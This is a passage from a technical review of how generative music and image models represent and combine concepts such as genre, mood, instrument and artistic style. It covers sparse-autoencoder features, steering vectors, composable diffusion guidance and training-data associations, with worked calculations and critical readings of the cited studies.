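Instruments were easier to change than genres. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues suggest that this is because a genre combines many features, whereas an instrument is more self-contained. Averaging the clips may also explain part of the difference. A piano's timbre is similar across 100 clips and could remain in the average, but the beats and chord changes of 100 jazz clips fall at different moments and would tend to blur.

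### Features from 160,000 clips

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), Singh, Cherep and Maes used sparse autoencoders to find out what else MusicGen distinguishes. They ran about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, through the small and large models and recorded the residual stream at five layers of each.

For each layer, the researchers trained autoencoders with four combinations of settings. The dictionary had 4 or 32 times as many features as the layer has units, and 32 or 100 features could be active at once. The researchers then tested the features on a separate set of tracks and dropped those active in more than 25% or fewer than 1% of them.

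This left 4,697 features across all 40 autoencoders. The large MusicGen model accounts for 4,527 of them, and 2,344 come from a single autoencoder trained on that model's second layer. Some features are duplicates. For example, three autoencoders trained on layer 36 of the large model each produced a feature for distorted rock. This repetition makes the feature more credible, but it also means the collection contains fewer than 4,697 distinct concepts.

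The researchers labelled some examples by hand. Several match established musical terms:

- hardstyle techno, a subgenre with a distinctive rhythm and production
- baroque harpsichord, which also responds to similar writing for strings
- rock guitar solos
- taiko and other low, resonant drums

The harpsichord feature responds to more than one instrument, so it may represent part of a style and not just a timbre.

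Other features group sounds that listeners can recognise as similar but that have no standard name. One responds to electronic beeps and glitches, another to a single sustained note on any instrument, and a third to wavering bell-like tones. A fourth responds to romantic pop piano that sounds computer-played, with rigid timing and little variation in loudness. Researchers would be unlikely to think of probing for this sound, but a user who asks for a "romantic piano ballad" might well get it.

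None of these examples is a mood, and the filtering may be one reason. A feature counts as active in a track if it is active at any moment, even for one slice of 20 milliseconds. A ten-second clip has about 500 slices, so a feature that was active at random in one slice per thousand would appear in

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

or 39% of the clips, and the researchers would drop it. The rule favours features that are concentrated in particular recordings, as those for genres and unusual instruments tend to be. A feature for minor chords, or for calm music, could easily occur in more than a quarter of the tracks and never reach the list.

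### Naming features without listening to them all

To interpret a feature, someone has to listen to the clips that activate it most and work out what they have in common. Singh and colleagues calculated how long that would take. A dictionary for the large model can have 65,536 features. If 1% of them are worth examining, with ten clips of ten seconds each, that makes

$$655 \times 10 \times 10\ \text{s} = 65{,}500\ \text{s} \approx 18.2\ \text{hours}$$

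for one autoencoder, before any time to think. At the same rate, all 4,697 features would take about 130 hours.

The researchers therefore automated the labelling in two ways. They joined each feature's ten strongest clips and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model that accepts audio, to name what the clips shared. They also ran the clips through Essentia, a set of audio classifiers that assign tags from fixed lists of genres, instruments and moods. CLAP then scored how well each label matched the clips.

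Eighty people checked the labels, 40 for each method. They heard three clips per feature, picked the best of several labels and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. Essentia's tags may have scored higher because they are broader. It's easier to be confident that three clips are all "electronic" than that they share a particular drum pattern. Ratings for labels of unrelated clips would show how much confidence people express when the clips have nothing in common.

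Automatic labels are especially risky for mood. Essentia's mood classifiers assign their top tags to every feature, including one that responds only to taiko drums. If the drum clips are mostly dramatic, that feature could be labeled "dramatic" even though it doesn't respond to other dramatic music.

### How many features can steer the music

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the features can change what MusicGen generates. They used the prompt "Simple melody" and steered with one feature at a time, at its highest activation in the clips that activate it most. A feature passed if steering made the output more similar, as measured by CLAP, to the ten clips that activated it most.

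Across the six autoencoders tested, 268 of 1,071 features (25%) passed, with rates from 15.3% to 35.1% depending on the autoencoder. For most features, steering brought the music no closer to the sounds that activate them. These features may detect something that MusicGen doesn't use, or the one steering strength the researchers tried may have been too high for many of them.

A listening test gives better evidence for the features that did work. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which of three versions in each set best matched an example of the feature. One version was unsteered, one was steered in a random direction with the same strength, and one was steered with the feature. Participants chose the version steered with the feature in 66 of 100 cases and each of the others in 17. Guessing would give about 33 for each. The comparison with random steering rules out the possibility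 that any strong disturbance would work as well. However, the sets came from the 50 most steerable features, so the 66% applies only to the best cases.

### From the sound of techno to the word "techno"

The researchers found these features by feeding recordings into MusicGen without a text prompt. The hardstyle feature shows that MusicGen distinguishes hardstyle from other music when it processes audio, but not whether or how the word "techno" in a prompt leads to that feature.

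Singh and colleagues chose this approach to find musical structure that people may have no words for. They also argue that studying the prompt's effect isn't practical yet, because open collections of captioned music are small and have unreliable captions, and because researchers have no established way to separate the text's contribution from the audio's.

The second problem is serious in an autoregressive model. If someone prompts MusicGen for techno and the feature is active after five seconds, the cause could be the prompt or the five seconds of techno already generated. The first few tokens are more informative because there is little or no earlier music to influence the feature. A researcher could compare its activation at those tokens with and without "techno" in the prompt, then suppress the feature and check whether the word still produces techno.

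Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty in diffusion models by working where the text enters the model. Staniszewski and colleagues did this in ACE-Step, where a few layers introduce most concepts. They steered the model using sparse autoencoder features in those layers.

### When pitch, timbre and loudness settle

In a diffusion model, different musical properties could form at different steps of the process. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang et al., 2025) tracks three such properties during generation in DiffRhythm, which produces full songs by a method closely related to diffusion.

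The researchers trained their sparse autoencoders on compressed audio, not on activations inside the generator. They then trained linear probes to read pitch, loudness and timbre from the features. For timbre, they used the spectral centroid, which measures brightness. They divided pitch into 66 classes, and loudness and timbre into 20 each.

DiffRhythm generated 95 seconds of music in 32 steps for each of 500 prompts. At every step $t$, the probes estimated how the clip was distributed over the classes. If $p_{t,k}$ is the share in class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes, the progress towards the final result is

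$$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|p_{t,k} - p_{0,k}|}{|p_{T,k} - p_{0,k}|}$$

where 0 is the starting noise and $T$ is the last step. If a pitch has a share of 0.02 at the start, 0.08 now and 0.10 at the end, its progress is 0.06/0.08, or 75%.

Pitch settled first, around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness came last and was still changing at the final step. Paek and colleagues conclude that the model establishes the notes before it refines texture and dynamics, much as image generators set the composition before the fine detail.

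Three things weaken this conclusion. The probes were trained on clean recordings, so they may be unreliable on a half-noisy latent. They were also much more accurate for pitch (75% to 87% across the kinds of compressed audio tested) than for timbre (17% to 46%), and a poor probe could make a property appear to settle late. Finally, the measure averages over the whole clip, so it registers which notes occur but not their order, and a melody could still be changing after "pitch" has settled.

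The study didn't cover genre or mood. If a song's sadness depends on its mix of notes, that mix may be fixed about two thirds of the way through generation, while a darker timbre could come later. Researchers would have to repeat the result with probes for mode, tempo and rhythm before they could say when "sad" takes effect.

### A chord as a family of twelve features

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might contain one feature for C major chords and another for D major chords without any sign that they are related. Lin and Xia (2026) looked for relations between features in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, using the fact that a musician can shift any piece up by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano.

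If the notes from C to B have the numbers 0 to 11, a C major chord consists of notes 0, 4 and 7. A semitone higher, it becomes C♯ major:

$$(0, 4, 7) \rightarrow (1, 5, 8) \rightarrow (2, 6, 9) \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow (11, 3, 6) \rightarrow (0, 4, 7)$$

After 12 steps, the chord returns to C major. The root changes at each step, but the distances between the notes stay the same. The 12 chords share the abstract concept "major chord", so a model could represent that concept as a ring of 12 related features instead of as one feature.

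To find such rings, Lin and Xia made copies of each recording at neighbouring pitches and trained a separate autoencoder on each of three pitch levels. They forced the three to use the same feature numbers at the same moment. If feature 40 responds to C major in one autoencoder, feature 40 in the next should respond to C♯ major. The researchers then looked in the original dictionary for the feature whose direction was most similar to that of the second feature 40. If that was feature 112, it follows feature 40 in the ring. Repeating this step gives the rest of the ring.

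The models, MuQ and MusicFM, analyse music and don't generate it. In each, the researchers found rings for major and minor chords. Once they had identified one chord in a ring, they could name the other 11 by counting. On Chinese pop songs with known chord boundaries, MuQ's rings gave the right root 85% of the time, compared with 84% for a probe trained on labelled chords. For root and quality together, the figures were 79% and 81%. (The researchers did use a chord probe to choose which stage of training to keep, so the method wasn't entirely free of labels.)

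MuQ also had a ring of features related to key. These features respond to the chord built on the fourth note of the scale. In B♭ major, for instance, one of them is active during E♭ chords. There was no ring for the home chord, although a linear probe could detect that chord to some extent.

Lin and Xia suspect that such a probe assembles the key from the chords. They tested this with a formula that scores each possible major key:

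$$\text{score} = M_0 + 0.4\,M_5 + 0.4\,M_7 + 0.1\max(m_2, m_9)$$

$M$ and $m$ are the activations for major and minor chords, and the subscripts count semitones above the key's home note. Suppose a passage has major-chord activations of 0.5 for C and 0.25 each for F and G, and minor-chord activations of 0.5 each for D and A. C major then scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75, while G major scores 0.50. Applied to MuQ's chord rings, with similar formulas for minor keys, this method found the exact key of 64% of the tracks in a large mixed collection. A successful key probe therefore does not prove that a model has a separate concept of key.

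### Could a genre or a mood form a family?

Lin and Xia's method can't show how music models represent genre or mood as it stands, because transposition changes neither. A sad jazz ballad is still sad and still jazz when played a semitone higher. In their terms, genre and mood would be fixed points under transposition, each forming a family with only one member. The same is true of rhythm. The 12-step rings may also result partly from the choice of a semitone as the step, and the activations were harder to interpret for blues and hip-hop.

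Another transformation might work better for mood. Speeding up a recording in small steps tends to make it sound livelier, so the features could form a chain from calm to excited. Unlike a chord ring, the chain wouldn't return to its starting point. The method allows for open chains, and one chain in MuQ seems to follow the melody. Rewriting a major piece in minor and back would give a family of two, which might correspond roughly to "happy" and "sad". Listeners would have to confirm that the features follow the mood and not just the tempo or the mode.

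Genre looks less promising, because no operation turns jazz into reggae and, applied again, turns reggae into something predictable. Genres do form a hierarchy, since hardstyle is a type of techno, which is a type of electronic music. Singh and colleagues saw hints of this in MusicGen. A layer 12 feature for wind-dominated folk drones shared five of its ten most strongly activating clips with a layer 36 feature for Eastern European folk wind music. The overlap shows that the two features respond to similar music, but not that the later one is built from the earlier one.

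## How models combine several concepts

A request for "a melancholy Baroque harbour" names a mood, a style and a subject, and the generator has to get all three into one picture. The concepts can meet in four places:

- in the text encoder, which mixes the words' meanings before the generator starts
- in the noise prediction, if the software runs the denoising network once per concept and adds the results
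- in the activations, where the directions for different concepts add up
- in the weights, which training has adapted to some combinations and which developers can also edit

With an ordinary prompt, the denoising network makes one prediction for the whole sentence. The encoder, activations and weights all contribute to that prediction, so it's hard to tell which is responsible for a result. Experiments that combine concepts by hand in just one of these places at a time are more informative.

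### In the text encoder

CLIP's token vectors draw only on the current and earlier words. The vector for "harbour" can therefore include the mood and style in "a melancholy Baroque harbour", but not in "a harbour, Baroque, melancholy". This means word order can affect the picture, although the end marker's vector draws on every word in both versions.

Some systems skip the sentence and average the embeddings of separate prompts. *Live Music Models* (2025) does this with MusicCoCa, an encoder that places text and recordings in the same space:

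$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, M(c_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $M(c_i)$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, and the user sets its weight, $w_i$. The researchers report that a weighted sum of the embeddings for "techno" and "flute" approximates the embedding for "techno flute". Users can also average the embeddings of several recordings, or of a recording and a text.

Techno and flute are easy to combine because one is a genre and the other an instrument. The average of "jazz" and "techno" lies between two genres, and the generator may not turn that point into music that sounds like both. Clashing moods could be even harder to combine. If the vectors for "happy" and "sad" differ from a neutral embedding in opposite directions, an equal average cancels both moods instead of producing a bittersweet song.

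### In the noise prediction

Classifier-free guidance already adds predictions together. To see what it adds, it helps to relate the noise prediction to probability. For a noisy latent $h$ and a prompt $c$, a well-trained network predicts approximately

$$\varepsilon_c \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_h \log p(h \mid c)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and the gradient $\nabla_h$ points towards latents that are more probable given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid h)$ is proportional to $p(h \mid c)/p(h)$, so

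$$\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_{\varnothing} \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_h \log p(c \mid h)$$

Subtracting this difference from the latent makes the prompt a more likely caption for it. Guidance multiplies the difference by $w$, which amounts to raising $p(c \mid h)$ to the power $w$. With $w = 2$, guidance treats a picture that fits the prompt four times as well as another as if it fitted 16 times as well.

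Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, extended the formula to several concepts:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\varepsilon_{c_i} - \varepsilon_{\varnothing})$$

To generate the melancholy Baroque harbour, the network would run four times at every step, once each for "melancholy", "Baroque" and "harbour" and once without a prompt. With a single concept, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance. The method needs no retraining. When the researchers split one long sentence about a pink sky, a sailboat and overwater bungalows into three prompts and added the predictions, the image generator GLIDE captured the bungalows more accurately than it did from the full sentence.

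They also tested the method on CLEVR, a set of synthetic scenes with simple coloured objects, by asking for objects at given positions. All the objects were in place in 86% of pictures with one requested object, 59% with two and 31% with three, compared with 71%, 28% and 7% for the best earlier method. If each object independently had an 86% chance of success, the results for two and three would be 75% and 65%, so the added predictions must interfere with one another.

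### The independence that the sum assumes

The formula follows from the assumption that

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid x)$$

This means the concepts are independent once the picture $x$ is known. If you can already see the picture, learning that its caption includes "Baroque" doesn't help you predict whether it also includes "melancholy".

Near-synonyms violate this assumption. Suppose a foggy harbour and a sunny one are equally common, and the word "gloomy" appears in 40% of captions for the foggy one and 10% of captions for the sunny one. A request for "gloomy" then makes the foggy harbour four times as likely as the sunny one. Suppose also that "gloomy" and "melancholy" always appear together in captions. Adding "melancholy" to the request provides no new information, so the ratio should stay at 4 to 1, but the formula multiplies the two factors and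 gives 16 to 1. This has the same effect as doubling the guidance.

The failures that Liu and colleagues observed were easier to spot. Combining "a bird" with "a flower" gave a bird-shaped object with the colours of a flower, and a dog with a sofa gave a sofa-shaped object covered in dog fur. These hybrids usually appeared when both objects belonged in the centre of the picture. In another case, a bear in a red forest came out as a red bear.

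Nothing in the formula says whether a furry sofa is a mistake. For that, we need a definition of a correct combination.

### When adding predictions gives the right picture

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, define one by specifying what each concept should contribute. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of pictures for "Baroque" and $p_2$ the distribution for "harbour". Each comes with a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts the relevant aspect, such as the style for $p_1$ and the subject for $p_2$. A distribution $\hat{p}$ is a projective composition if

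$$\Pi_i \sharp\, \hat{p} = \Pi_i \sharp\, p_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $\Pi_i \sharp\, p$ is the distribution of $\Pi_i$'s outputs for pictures drawn from $p$. In other words, someone who looked only at the styles of the combined pictures would find the same mix as in the generator's Baroque pictures, and someone who looked only at the subjects would find the same mix as in its harbour pictures. The combined pictures can be unlike anything that either prompt produces alone.

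Adding predictions achieves this if every concept controls its own set of features, $M_i$, and leaves all the others as they are in a common background distribution $p_b$. The sets must not overlap and must be independent of one another. The sum of predictions then corresponds to

$$\hat{p}(x) \propto p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)} = p_b(x_{M_b}) \prod_i p_i(x_{M_i})$$

where $M_b$ contains the features that no concept controls. Outside $M_i$, $p_i$ and $p_b$ are the same and cancel, so each concept affects only its own features.

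"Melancholy" and "Baroque" probably don't meet this condition, because both tend to make pictures dark. Suppose that 30% of background pictures are dark, compared with 80% of Baroque pictures and 70% of melancholy ones. The formula gives

$$\text{dark: } 0.3 \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 1.87, \qquad \text{light: } 0.7 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.09$$

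After rescaling, 96% of the combined pictures are dark, a larger share than for either concept alone. If the two words are independent given the picture, this is the correct share for pictures that are both Baroque and melancholy. But the result isn't a projective composition if darkness counts as part of either concept, and a user who wanted ordinary Baroque lighting would find the picture too dark.

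The choice of background also matters. Bradley and colleagues combined up to nine models that had each learned to place a single object at a given location. This worked for several objects before the quality declined when the background was an empty scene, but combining many objects often produced none when the background was the usual choice, the model's prediction without any condition. The usual choice works better if the training pictures are cluttered, because a random scene then looks like a set of independently placed objects. This helps explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose training scenes had one to five objects but a label for only one.

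### What this implies for style with content

A style affects nearly every pixel, so "Baroque" and "harbour" can't control separate pixels. They might still control separate features in some other representation of the picture. Bradley and colleagues prove that the formula for $\hat{p}$ remains correct if such a representation exists and one can convert pictures into it and back without loss, even if nobody knows what the representation is.

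However, the proof covers the distribution but not the procedure for drawing pictures from it. Ordinary denoising is guaranteed to produce the right pictures only if the conversion is a rotation or reflection (an orthogonal transform). In one experiment, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Yellow objects looked much like the grey background in the red and green channels, so in effect they changed only the blue channel, which the three compatible colours left unchanged. A suitable conversion exists for the other colours too, but more elaborate sampling methods also failed to combine them with yellow.

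In SDXL, combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave a strange result, because both prompts control the main subject. The researchers also fine-tuned SDXL on 30 photos of one author's dog. Adding the fine-tuned model's predictions to those for an oil painting in the style of van Gogh produced paintings of that dog. The researchers say that combining style and content consistently works well in practice, though they don't claim that their conditions hold exactly in real generators.

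The conditions may hold well enough for many styles. Artists' names are riskier, since Ferrara and colleagues found that a name can add clothes or a woman to an image as well as a manner of painting. It then overlaps with the words that are supposed to determine the subject. Combining two styles, two genres or two moods should cause the most trouble, because they compete for the same features.

### In the activations

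The same problem appears when researchers add steering vectors, which they typically build from the average difference between runs with and without a concept. Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (0.3,\ 0.954), \qquad v_1 + v_2 = (1.3,\ 0.954)$$

The strength of a concept is the dot product of the sum with its direction:

$$(v_1 + v_2)\cdot v_1 = 1.3, \qquad (v_1 + v_2)\cdot v_2 = 0.39 + 0.91 = 1.3$$

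When two concept vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding them gives each concept a strength of 1.3 instead of 1, because each vector contains some of the other. With three such concepts, each reaches 1.6. Two concepts with a cosine of −0.3 would weaken each other to 0.7. Multiplying both vectors by $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$ corrects the first case, but choosing that factor requires measuring the cosine. Later layers also process the sum nonlinearly, so 30% more of a direction may not look or sound 30% stronger.

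Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, measured the cosines between concept vectors in SDXL, using 24 prompts that each named one of eight animals, seven art styles, six foods or three accessories. For each prompt, Bradley averaged the activations over ten seeds at a high noise level and subtracted the average without a prompt. The cosines were 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. If these figures carry over to steering vectors, adding two art styles at full strength would push each to about 1.4 times full strength, and adding a style and an animal would push each to about 1.3 times.

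Bradley interprets the gap as evidence that SDXL partly separates styles from subjects. But the theory requires a cosine of zero between concepts that combine independently, and 0.3 is well above that. Part of the similarity may come from a shift that any prompt causes relative to no prompt. In the activations, the similarity within categories was 1.4 to 1.6 times the similarity between them. The ratio for pixels was 1.42, so the activations separate the categories only a little better than the pixels do. Bradley calls the SDXL experiments merely suggestive. None of the prompts named a mood.

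### Nine combinations in ACE-Step

Staniszewski and colleagues steered the music model ACE-Step with sums of two or three equally weighted steering vectors, using 100 tracks of 30 seconds for each combination. As in their tests of single concepts, the score is higher when the music becomes more similar to the concept for the same amount of change to the original sound. The table shows the results for steering only layers 7 and 8, with vectors built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or from average differences.

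| Combination | SAE, MuQ | SAE, CLAP | Average differences, MuQ | Average differences, CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano + violin | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| Jazz + slower tempo | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.103 | 0.050 |
| Acoustic guitar + female vocals | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| Piano + male vocals | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| Piano + female vocals | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
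| Piano + violin + jazz | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| Piano + violin + slower tempo | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| Acoustic guitar + male vocals + darker mood | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| Acoustic guitar + female vocals + brighter mood | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.047 |

Jazz with a slower tempo did well on both MuQ and CLAP. Piano with violin had the highest SAE score on MuQ but the second lowest on CLAP, so it's unclear whether it worked. All the pairs with vocals scored poorly on MuQ. This may be due to MuQ rather than the music, because vocals also scored low on MuQ when steered alone, and the researchers had chosen CLAP to judge vocals when they looked for the important layers.

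With average differences, steering only layers 7 and 8 beat steering every layer in all nine combinations, as measured by both MuQ and CLAP.

Each of these scores is an average across the individual concepts, so it can't be used to tell whether every concept survived. With SAE features and MuQ, jazz alone had scored 0.318 and a slower tempo alone 0.100. The pair's score of 0.110 could mean that both improved by 0.11, but it could equally mean that jazz improved by 0.20 and the tempo by 0.02, in which case the tempo hardly changed.

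The lowest score, an average of 0.018, came from combining acoustic guitar, female vocals and a brighter mood. Separately, they scored 0.205, 0.044 and 0.023. Together, their scores totaled only 0.054, so if the guitar had kept its 0.205, the other two would have to total −0.151, meaning that the music moved away from at least one of them. More likely, the guitar lost most of its effect. Some loss is normal because the concepts share the permitted amount of change, but the average can't show how they shared it.

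Acoustic guitar with male vocals and a darker mood scored 0.063, although its three parts, scored separately, averaged only slightly better than those of the other combination (0.098 compared with 0.091). The two combinations scored almost the same with average differences, so the contrast may come from the particular SAE features rather than from the darker combination being more natural for the model. None of the nine combinations pairs two genres or two moods, the cases where interference is most likely.

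### In the weights

Developers can store a concept as a small change to a model's weights, often in a compact form called a LoRA, and add several such changes to the same model. If $A$ is the change for a style and $B$ the change for a subject, a single layer computes

$$(W + A + B)\,h = Wh + Ah + Bh$$

and the contributions simply add up. They no longer do so over two layers. Leaving aside the nonlinear operations between them, the product $(W_2 + A_2 + B_2)(W_1 + A_1 + B_1)$ contains the terms $A_2 B_1$ and $B_2 A_1$. In these, the style change in one layer acts on the output of the subject change in the other, which never happened while the developers trained $A$ and $B$ separately. Bradley and colleagues note that successful methods of this kind typically need concepts that are close to perpendicular.

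Concept Sliders, which are weight changes that a user can scale up or down, did fairly well for single concepts in tests by Staniszewski and colleagues. The sliders' average score with MuQ was 0.086. Restricting them to layers 7 and 8 reduced that score by 21%, whereas the same restriction helped activation steering. The researchers didn't combine sliders in their test of nine combinations, so the two methods can't be compared on that test.

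### How a model learns to combine

No training set pairs every style with every subject, so a generator must sometimes combine concepts that were never paired in training. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied how this ability develops in a small diffusion model trained on synthetic data. The model first memorised its training examples, then learned to generate combinations increasingly different from them. The ability to produce new combinations appeared suddenly because it depends on the product of several separate abilities.

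Suppose a generator gets the mood, style and subject of a prompt right equally often and independently. As its success rate for each rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, its success rate for all three together rises from 3% to 22% to 73%. Steady progress on single concepts can therefore look like a sudden jump on a prompt that combines them, such as "a melancholy Baroque harbour". A model that fails on such prompts early in training may just be unreliable on each concept, rather than lacking a separate skill of combining them.

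Bradley found that whether a model learns to combine concepts can depend on the form of its labels. The study compared models that had the same architecture and training pictures and differed only in how they received the objects' locations. The models trained on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects, then had to place more than three in one picture.

| How the model received locations | Most objects it could place |
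|---|---|
| Grid showing every object | 7 |
| Grid showing one random object | 2 |
| List of coordinates for every object | 3 |
| Grid showing one random object, with a local architecture | 9 |

These are upper limits, because a model only had to succeed sometimes at each number of objects. Even so, the difference between the grid and the list is striking, since both give every object's location. In the successful grid model, each part of the picture responded mainly to nearby pixels and nearby locations on the grid. The local architecture in the last row forces the model to work this way, and it made a previously failing model succeed with the same data and labels. This is good evidence that limiting what each part of the picture depends on can cause a model to generalise, at least for object locations.

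SDXL doesn't seem to limit words to particular places in the same way. Bradley took a prompt that put a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right, replaced one word at a time with padding, and measured how the model's prediction changed. Each word had nearly the same influence at different positions in the picture, and SDXL rarely placed all three animals correctly. This even influence is a problem for placing animals but not for applying a style, which should affect the whole picture.

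It's also difficult to show that SDXL has combined anything new, because its training data is undisclosed. Bradley therefore examined a model trained on a known collection of Flickr images. That model could generate a cow jumping over a candlestick, a scene the collection did not contain. These experiments did not test whether models learn to combine moods with styles in the same way.

### Two styles, two genres or clashing moods

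When two concepts affect the same features in conflicting ways, a model could mix them, alternate between them, or let one dominate. Few studies have directly tested two art movements or two musical genres in one prompt, but experiments with other concepts show what to expect from different ways of combining them.

*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari et al., 2025) compares four methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 25 denoising steps. Most of its illustrations use pairs such as a lion and a cat.

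| Method | Typical result | Can order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two prompts' embeddings | a hybrid, or nearly one concept alone | no |
| Switch from the first prompt to the second partway through | shape from the first, details from the second | yes |
| Alternate between the prompts at every step | often a blend for similar concepts, sometimes none | yes |
| Give the first prompt to the U-Net's encoder and middle, and the second to its decoder | form from the first, surface from the second | yes |

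When a generator alternates between prompts, they all shape the same picture, because every step works on the same latent. Switching once from one prompt to another is more predictable and fits the finding by Tinaz and colleagues that composition settles before style. Switching too early can almost erase the first concept, and switching too late can make the picture look cartoonish. To get a Baroque harbour, one would start with "harbour" and switch to "Baroque", since the reverse order could produce a Baroque interior's layout with a few nautical details.

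By the same mechanism, two styles should each affect different aspects of the image instead of mixing evenly. Starting with Cubism and switching to Impressionism should give a Cubist arrangement with Impressionist colour and brushwork, and the reverse order should give a quite different image. In the experiments by Olearo and colleagues, reversing the order of "peacock" and "eagle" could turn a peacock with an eagle's beak into an eagle with a peacock's plumage.

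The paper correctly calls averaging embeddings symmetric, since $0.5a + 0.5b$ equals $0.5b + 0.5a$, but contradicts this elsewhere by saying that averaging tends to favour the second prompt. If the second concept often dominated, the reason must be the concepts themselves or the random seed, not the order of the prompts.

The seed strongly affects the result. Pictures of a lion and a cat made from the same starting noise tend to share a pose and layout, which carries over into the blend. Across ten seeds, the split U-Net gave subtle but stable blends, while alternation sometimes gave no visible blend and occasionally a very good one. A study with 100 participants and 22 pairs found no method that was best for every kind of pair. A single impressive blend of two styles is therefore weak evidence that a method or model can mix them reliably.

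In a music prompt, a genre word can bring its own mood and override the one the user asked for. *Video-Guided Text-to-Music Generation Using Public Domain Movie Collections* (2025) tested prompts for film soundtracks. When asked for music for a peaceful scene in a thriller, both baseline models overemphasised "thriller" and produced music that didn't suit the scene. Adding the film's genre to a prompt often made the music worse, while adding the mood improved it. These findings rest on the researchers' own judgement.

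Genre steering in MusicGen works more like switching prompts. In experiments by Joe and colleagues, steered music kept features of the original recording, such as its tempo and melodic line. A rock recording steered towards classical music can therefore keep its melody while its instruments and texture change. These experiments moved music from one genre to another, so they don't show how MusicGen would handle a prompt that combines genres, such as "jazz techno".

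To find out which concept wins, a researcher could generate clips for "peaceful", "thriller" and both together, and have listeners rate how aroused the music sounds. If $s$ is the average rating, the share of the change that "thriller" achieves is

$$\lambda = \frac{s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{peaceful}}}{s_{\text{thriller}} - s_{\text{peaceful}}}$$

With ratings of 3 for "peaceful", 7 for "thriller" and 6 for the two combined, $\lambda$ is 0.75, so the result is closer to the thriller. A value of 0.5 would be ambiguous, because every clip might be moderately tense, half might be calm and half tense, or each might alternate between the two. Rating short sections of individual clips would distinguish these cases. Repeating the test with "a thriller soundtrack for a peaceful scene" would show whether word order affects which concept dominates.

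## Where the associations come from in the training data

If "thriller" outweighs "peaceful" in a prompt, the most likely reason is the music paired with each word in the training data. Generators learn these associations from captions and tags, even when two things only tend to appear together.

### From captions to colour and tempo

In training, a diffusion model's errors are smallest, on average, if it predicts

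$$\varepsilon_c = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid h_t, c]$$

which is the average noise over all the training pictures that fit both the noisy latent $h_t$ and the caption $c$. Suppose 25% of all pictures are mainly blue, but the share is 60% among those with "melancholy" in the caption. When noise hides nearly everything, the word is a good clue to the colour, so the network makes smaller errors if it shifts its prediction towards blue. It makes no difference whether painters chose blue to express sadness or photographers just tend to write "melancholy" under pictures taken at dusk.

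Music generators learn in much the same way. If tracks tagged "sad" are slower than average, MusicGen can predict their audio tokens better by assigning a higher probability to widely spaced beats. A tag normally applies to a whole track, without specifying which of the track's properties it describes. Researchers have used the tags "folk, singersongwriter. instruments: classicalguitar." as a prompt. If most folk recordings in the training data feature a guitar, the word "folk" alone may be enough to make the model generate guitar sounds.

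This explanation follows from how training works, but confirming it for a particular word would mean counting the colours or tempos that appear with that word in the actual training data. The text encoder may also add associations from its own training data.

Captions are also unreliable. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied famous people and artists' styles in LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions named a person or artist showed that person or style. Models also train on the other 40%, so a name can become linked to whatever those pictures show.

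An artist's usual subjects can become part of the style in the same way. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that this is why SDXL put clothes on the Rembrandt cow and added a woman to the Kirchner carrot. If most pictures captioned with Kirchner's name contain a woman, predicting a woman reduces the model's error just as predicting his colours does. But this is only an inference, because the researchers didn't count the women or clothes in the training pictures or retrain the model without them. One test would be to fine-tune a model on pictures by an invented artist, once with women in most of them and once with no women, and then ask each version for a carrot in that artist's style.

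Names of recent artists are common in captions too. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) examined 100 artists in LAION and found that the names of the 45 it classed as not yet in the public domain occurred about as often as those of the other 55.

### How many pictures it takes to imitate a style

Verma and colleagues wanted to find the imitation threshold, the number of training pictures a model needs before it can reproduce a style recognisably. Ideally, they would have trained many models with different numbers of pictures by the same artist, but they estimated that this could cost about $10 million for a single concept. Instead, they compared different artists within models that already existed:

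1. They chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists, some common in the training data and some rare.
2. For each artist, they searched the captions for the name and used a style descriptor to discard pictures that didn't show the style. This gave the artist's count.
3. They generated 1,000 pictures per artist, using five prompts with 200 seeds each.
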